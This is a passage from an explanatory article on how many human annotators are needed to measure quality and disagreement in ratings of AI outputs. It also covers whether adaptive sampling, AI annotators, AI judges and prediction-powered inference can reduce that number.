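| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| Adults with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

The measured gap between generated images and photographs was twice as large for the last group of annotators as for the first, and more annotations from the first group would not have removed this difference. Otani and colleagues suspect the first group was inattentive, since it also worked fastest.

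Replacing general labels with more specific questions and labels also raised alpha, from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched the text.

### Scoring individual images and videos

A pilot study can make three annotations per item look sufficient when the model's average score is stable but the scores of individual images are not. Suppose ten people rate 15 images from one model, and ratings of the same image have a standard deviation of one point. If the researcher uses only three of the ten people's ratings, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.58 points for a single image's score but only 0.15 points for the model's average, because the errors largely cancel across the 15 images.

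The same pilot would show little about agreement. Adding annotators makes the estimate of alpha more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. With 15 images and three annotators, an alpha of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15, so estimates between 0.2 and 0.8 would be unsurprising. The researcher could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the number of annotators.

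*Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos* (2020) includes a similar check on real data. All 85 viewers rated 30 of the videos, and the other videos had about 43 ratings each. The researchers drew random subsets of the viewers and found that the mean opinion scores stayed nearly constant across subset sizes. They took this as a sign that the number of viewers had little effect. But the average over many random subsets should be the same for any subset size, so the spread between subsets is more informative. That spread tended to be larger with fewer than 40 viewers. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018), which collected just over 200 ratings per video, the results kept improving noticeably up to about 200 ratings.

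The next table shows how the number of annotations affects the results for individual images. It again assumes standard deviations of one point within and between images, which gives a single rating a reliability of 0.5. This is close to the alphas of 0.41 and 0.48 that Otani and colleagues found for ordinary captions. A reliability of 0.5 also implies a correlation of 0.96 between two groups of 24 viewers, which is the lowest that Pinson and colleagues observed.

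| Annotations per image (K) | Margin of error for one image | Chance of correctly ordering two images half a point apart | Highest correlation a perfect scorer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.96 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 3 | ±1.13 | 73% | 0.87 |
| 12 | ±0.57 | 89% | 0.96 |
| 15 | ±0.51 | 91% | 0.97 |
| 24 | ±0.40 | 96% | 0.98 |

Three annotations are too few to tell whether an image is "fair" or "good". The 12 annotations per item in Q-Eval-100K's test set are almost as good as the ITU's 15, but two images still have to differ by about 0.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Collecting 15 per item would have required 120,000 more annotations for the test set, or 3 million instead of 960,000 for the whole dataset.

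Zhang and colleagues also checked annotation quality against experts' scores for 5,000 items. They accepted a batch of annotations only if its rank correlation with the expert scores was above 0.8. This makes the scores more consistent but moves them towards the experts' taste, so they may not represent ordinary viewers.

A fixed threshold can also exclude careful annotators. With a reliability of 0.5, one person's ratings have an expected correlation of only 0.71 with the population's averages, so many careful annotators would fail a threshold of 0.8 if researchers applied it to each person separately. A correlation-based screening method in BT.500 partly avoids this problem. Its threshold is either a fixed value (0.7 or 0.85, depending on the type of test) or one standard deviation below the panel's average correlation, whichever is lower.

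### Training and testing an automatic scorer

Many researchers collect ratings to train a model that predicts mean opinion scores, so that people don't have to rate every new image. A model can learn from a few annotations per item, so Q-Eval-100K suits this purpose. It has at least three annotations for each of its 80,000 training items. Its test set has 20,000 items with four times as many annotations per item, so the training and test sets each contain half of all the annotations.

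The number of annotations in the test set limits how well a scorer can appear to perform. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, define an item's true quality as the average that its ratings approach as the number of people grows. Even a scorer that predicts this exactly has an expected squared error of

V_w / K

where V_w is the average within-item variance. If V_w is 1, the error is 0.33 with three annotations and 0.08 with 12. The limit on its correlation is the square root of the averages' reliability, shown in the last column of the previous table. A scorer with a correlation of 0.85 has almost reached it on a test set with three annotations per item, but still has room to improve on one with 12.

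Calculating these limits requires the individual ratings or at least their variance. Some large datasets publish only averages, so Pieper and Voran suggest using either variances from other tests or a statistical model of how people vote. They found that the model's limits agreed very well with those from 18 tests that included variances.

As with the Brier score, a small K adds the same expected squared error to every scorer, so with enough items the better of two scorers should still rank higher. A larger K is more useful for measuring how good a scorer is, or for finding which individual images it misjudges.

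Ku and colleagues found in ImagenHub that, on all but one type of task, no existing automatic metric correlated above 0.2 with human ratings. Alpha was above 0.4 for 76% of the models. If one annotation has a reliability of 0.4, the noise left in an average of three would multiply a metric's correlation by about 0.82. Correcting for this raises 0.2 only to about 0.25, so the small number of annotators does not explain why the metrics did so poorly.

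## Can selective collection or AI annotators reduce the number of people needed?

Selective collection can reduce the number of human annotations needed to find majority labels, and AI annotators can reduce the number needed to estimate an average over a dataset. Neither is yet a reliable way to measure how people's labels vary on each item.

### Adding annotations where people disagree

Adaptive collection starts with a few annotations per item and adds more only where annotators disagree. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2014) recommended an early version in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*. They collected 25 new annotations for each of 600 replies from online debates, including 400 on which earlier annotations had been inconclusive. On those 400, three annotations gave the same label as all 25 about 80% of the time, and ten did so nearly 90% of the time. They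 concluded that three annotations are usually enough, and that researchers should collect up to seven when the first ones are highly ambiguous. They did not test this rule by using it to collect new data, and their aim was a stable majority label.

The idea works well for that aim. Suppose a researcher collects three annotations per item and adds four more unless all three agree.

| True split | Average annotations | Right majority: this rule | Right majority: always five | Right majority: always seven |
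|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 5.9 | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| 80/20 | 4.9 | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| 95/5 | 3.6 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The rule is almost as accurate as seven annotations for every item, and it costs about half as much when most items are clear.

Selective collection is much less suitable for label distributions. Suppose the researcher starts with five annotations per image and adds 15 if they split. An image that 80% of people would call harmful gets five identical annotations 33% of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). The researcher then collects no more, and the dataset records unanimous agreement. Over many such images, the average recorded share of "harmful" annotations is 85% instead of 80%, because an image gets more annotations only if the first five people disagree.

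The remedy is to also give extra annotations to a random sample of the unanimous images, and to give those images more weight in the average. Suppose 1,000 images all have an 80/20 split. The first five annotations will disagree on about 672 of them and agree on the other 328. The researcher adds 15 annotations to each of the 672, and to a random fifth of the 328, or about 66. Each of these 66 counts five times in the average, because it also represents four unanimous images that got no extra annotations. The expected average is then exactly 80%. This takes about 16,000 annotations instead of the 20,000 needed to give every image 20, and the reduction is larger when most images are clear. But the weights correct only averages over the dataset, so the individual records of the other 262 unanimous images are still misleading.

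Researchers could also predict which items people will dispute before collecting any ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion. Its predictions of rating variance correlated moderately with the actual variance. However, the models often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views, which are the items that most need extra annotators. Random extra sampling would also help here.

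### What active learning assumes

Active learning applies a similar idea to training data. A model trains on the items that people have already labelled, and the researcher uses it to select the next ones for them to label, often those the model is least certain about. The cycle then repeats. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* lists three common assumptions: each item has one true label, the annotator always gives that label, and all items cost the same to annotate.

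These assumptions often fail for subjective items. A model may be uncertain about an image because it has seen few similar ones, in which case one more label helps. But if it is uncertain because people disagree about the image, a label from one person hides the disagreement. Some methods collect repeat labels, but they generally treat disagreement as an error to correct. The paper proposes using probabilities as labels, selecting annotators as well as items, and comparing the model's uncertainty with that of the annotators.

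Items selected this way are not a random sample, so a test set built from them would contain too many difficult cases. Using a separate random sample for the test set avoids this problem.

### How well AI models stand in for people

Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters) the same rating instructions as DIVE's human annotators. The average rank correlation between its harm ratings and people's was only 0.02. Adding an annotator's gender, age group and ethnicity to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.23, and adding example ratings as well made no real difference.

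This increase is weak evidence that the model can represent different groups. The researchers calculated each correlation within one demographic group, so the description in the prompt was the same for every image. The correlation also rose by a similar amount for all groups. The original prompt may have worked badly for this model. Disagreement among people also limits how high the correlation can be. With an alpha of 0.24, even a perfect prediction of the average rating would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.49 with one person's ratings, and rank correlations are usually lower.

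*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Larger models were usually better at predicting which items people would disagree on. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label almost always worked better than sampling the model's own answers.

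Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step brought them closer to the split among human annotators in 70% of comparisons on highly disputed items. But models trained to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers were closer than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on those items. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer may be unsuitable for questions with several defensible answers.

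More recent models also have difficulty with emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers from each of four models on each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The table compares these models with RoBERTa, a much smaller model already trained on this dataset.

| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | Entropy correlation |
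|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Each comment had only three to five human annotations, so sampling error worsens all of these figures. The comparison may also favour RoBERTa, because some of the 2,000 comments could have been in its training data. Even so, the four general models were poor at identifying which comments people label differently. They did best on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as realization.

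*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences between two chatbot answers. People also disagree with each other about which answer is better, so no model could reach 100%. GPT-5.2 and the models in the table are no longer among the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

Another option is to give a model people's explanations for their labels. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) used a few labels and explanations per item from VariErr NLI to help models estimate how 100 people would label each item. In one test, the researchers trained a small classifier on different estimates and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the human label distributions.

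| Source of the training distributions | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 100 people per item | 0.077 |
| Original MNLI labels | 0.102 |
| AI models with human explanations | 0.118 to 0.287, depending on the set-up |
| VariErr NLI annotators | 0.186 |

The best AI estimates were better than the labels of the few people who wrote the explanations, but worse than the original MNLI labels, about five per item. Explanations take longer to write than labels, so this may not save money. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that model-written explanations worked about as well as human-written ones if a few human labels guided the choice among them. Both studies cover only textual entailment.

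Researchers can also fine-tune a model directly on human label distributions, but this requires the repeated labels they hope to avoid collecting. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of items labeled this way, according to Ni and colleagues, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) notes that most datasets have only one annotation per item.

### Why disagreement between models is not human disagreement

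People disagree partly because they have different values and experiences, while repeated answers from one AI model differ because the software picks words at random. Twenty answers from a model are therefore not equivalent to answers from 20 annotators. A higher temperature setting makes the answers more varied without adding anyone's point of view. In the emotion study, GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was 0.22 at the lowest temperature and 0.21 at the highest.

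Using different models helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts, and used the Brier score to compare the models' label shares with those of 100 people. On the MNLI part, the expected error is 0.454 for one randomly chosen person's label and 0.454 / m for labels from m people. The 32 models had an error of 0.197, so they were worth 0.454 / 0.197, or 2.3 people.

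The same models were worth 3.8 people on the SNLI part and 3.4 on the third part, which asks for the likelier explanation of an event. A different set of 32 models was worth only 1.5 people on toxic comments. Adding more models would barely help, because averaging can't remove the errors they share. The study estimates that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people on the three ChaosNLI parts.

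Disagreement between models contains some information about human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested changed their answers between prompts more often on texts that human coders disputed, though Mistral showed the opposite pattern. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that earlier studies found a partial match between model and human disagreement, which varied by model.

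Models can also disagree for technical reasons. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined three AI safety judges' verdicts on requests and responses about images into a five-level scale from safe to unsafe, with the middle levels for cases where the judges disagreed. One judge accepts only text, so it might disagree with the others simply because it could not process the image.

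As a check, three people compared pairs of items from different levels and chose the riskier one, with ties allowed. They agreed with the scale's order 71% of the time and reversed it 11% of the time. This supports using the scale to measure risk, but it doesn't show that people disagree about the items in the middle.

### How many AI judges a benchmark needs

Many benchmarks use an AI judge to score the answers of the systems they compare. The number of judges needed for a stable ranking is a separate question from how many people they could replace. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied it with 350,000 judgements, mostly of 42 systems. If R judges each score all N items, the reliability of the systems' average scores is

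Reliability = V_s / (V_s + V_si / N + V_sj / R + V_e / (N × R))

V_s is the variance of the systems' true averages. V_si measures how much the differences between systems change from item to item, V_sj measures how much they change from judge to judge, and V_e is the remaining variance. As with human annotators, adding items does not reduce the V_sj term, so with one judge, reliability can't exceed V_s / (V_s + V_sj) no matter how many items are used.

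The table shows this limit and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items when each judge scores every answer three times.

| Items from | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

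The numbers for nine judges are often larger because that panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. The figure of 25 also depends on using only 30 items. A limit of 0.600 means V_sj is two-thirds of V_s, so three judges of the same kind would be enough with unlimited items. More items can therefore reduce the number of judges needed, but on MT-Bench one judge would not be enough however many items were used.

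Changing the question can help more than adding judges. On matched MT-Bench data, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 when they used the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs to appear in both orders.

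None of these figures shows how many people are needed or whether the judges agree with people. If every judge preferred long answers, their rankings would be very reliable but could still differ from human preferences.

### Showing people an AI's suggestions

People can also review an AI's labels instead of labelling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and a control group saw none.

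| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in people's answers. The F1 score with suggestions comes from a group that saw the suggestions in plain text. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the conversations. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them.

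Annotators also took longer with suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did feel more confident.

If five people see the same AI suggestion, their answers are no longer independent, so the usual calculations overstate how much their agreement means. Schroeder and colleagues note that higher agreement is a good sign only if the AI's suggestions are more accurate than people's own judgements, which is hard to establish for subjective questions. To measure disagreement or test a model, researchers should collect people's answers before showing them any suggestions.

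### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

AI labels can help to estimate an average even when they are biased, as long as people label a random sample of the same items. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists many recent uses of it in AI evaluation. In its simplest form,

Estimate = average AI label for all items + average of (human label − AI label) for the sample

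Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 images as harmful. People then label a random 500 of those images and mark 38% as harmful, while the model marked 29% of the same 500. The model's rate is 9 points too low on the sample, so the combined estimate is 30% plus 9 points, or 39%.

A refinement called power tuning gives the AI labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. The table shows how many human annotations are then needed to match the precision of 1,000 human annotations alone.

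| Correlation (ρ) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations needed | 960 | 750 | 510 | 190 |

Disagreement limits this saving. A model given only the item can predict how ratings differ between items, but not how they differ between people who judge the same item. With one annotation per item, ρ² therefore can't exceed the reliability of a single rating. If that reliability is 0.24, as in the strengthening sentences of SCRIBE, even a perfect model can't reduce 1,000 annotations below 760.

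Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, extended the method to averages for separate groups. They first used a random sample of human annotations to predict, from demographics, which annotators the AI's labels would be least accurate for. They then sampled those annotators more often and weighted each annotation by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every annotator had some chance of being selected, for the same reason that adaptive collection has to include some unanimous items.

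The table shows their results for GPT-5.2 on offensive comments. Each combined estimate used 200 of 1,000 human annotations, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times. Errors are in percentage points, and the first column of figures gives the share of confidence intervals that contained the group's true average.

| Method | Intervals containing the average | Average error, three age groups | Error, age 50 and over |
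|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 12% | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 told the annotator's demographics | 13% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with example ratings | 53% | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Combined, random sampling | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Combined, adaptive sampling | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The human annotations made a large difference, but telling the model about the annotator had almost no effect. Adaptive sampling slightly reduced the error for the oldest group, for which GPT-5.2 was least accurate, but increased the average error. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend it for improving estimates for particular groups rather than as a better method overall.

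AI labels can also guide which items people should annotate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) divides items into groups and assigns more human labels to groups where an AI judge's scores predict more varied human answers. For example, if the judge gives a 50% chance of harm in one group of images and 98% in another group of equal size, the best way to divide 250 human labels is about 195 for the first and 55 for the second. If the judge is right, the variance of the estimated average is about 24% lower than with 125 labels each. If people are instead evenly split in both groups, the variance is about 46% higher. The estimate is unbiased in both cases if people label a random sample within each group and each group is weighted by its true share of the images.

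The AI's labels for individual items can be inaccurate even when the average is valid. Suppose 60% of people would call each of two images harmful, but a model predicts 90% for one and 30% for the other. Its average is right, so the correction is zero, even though both predictions are wrong by 30 points. Researchers can't detect these errors from people's labels for other images, so to learn how people divide over a particular image, they still have to ask enough people about that image.
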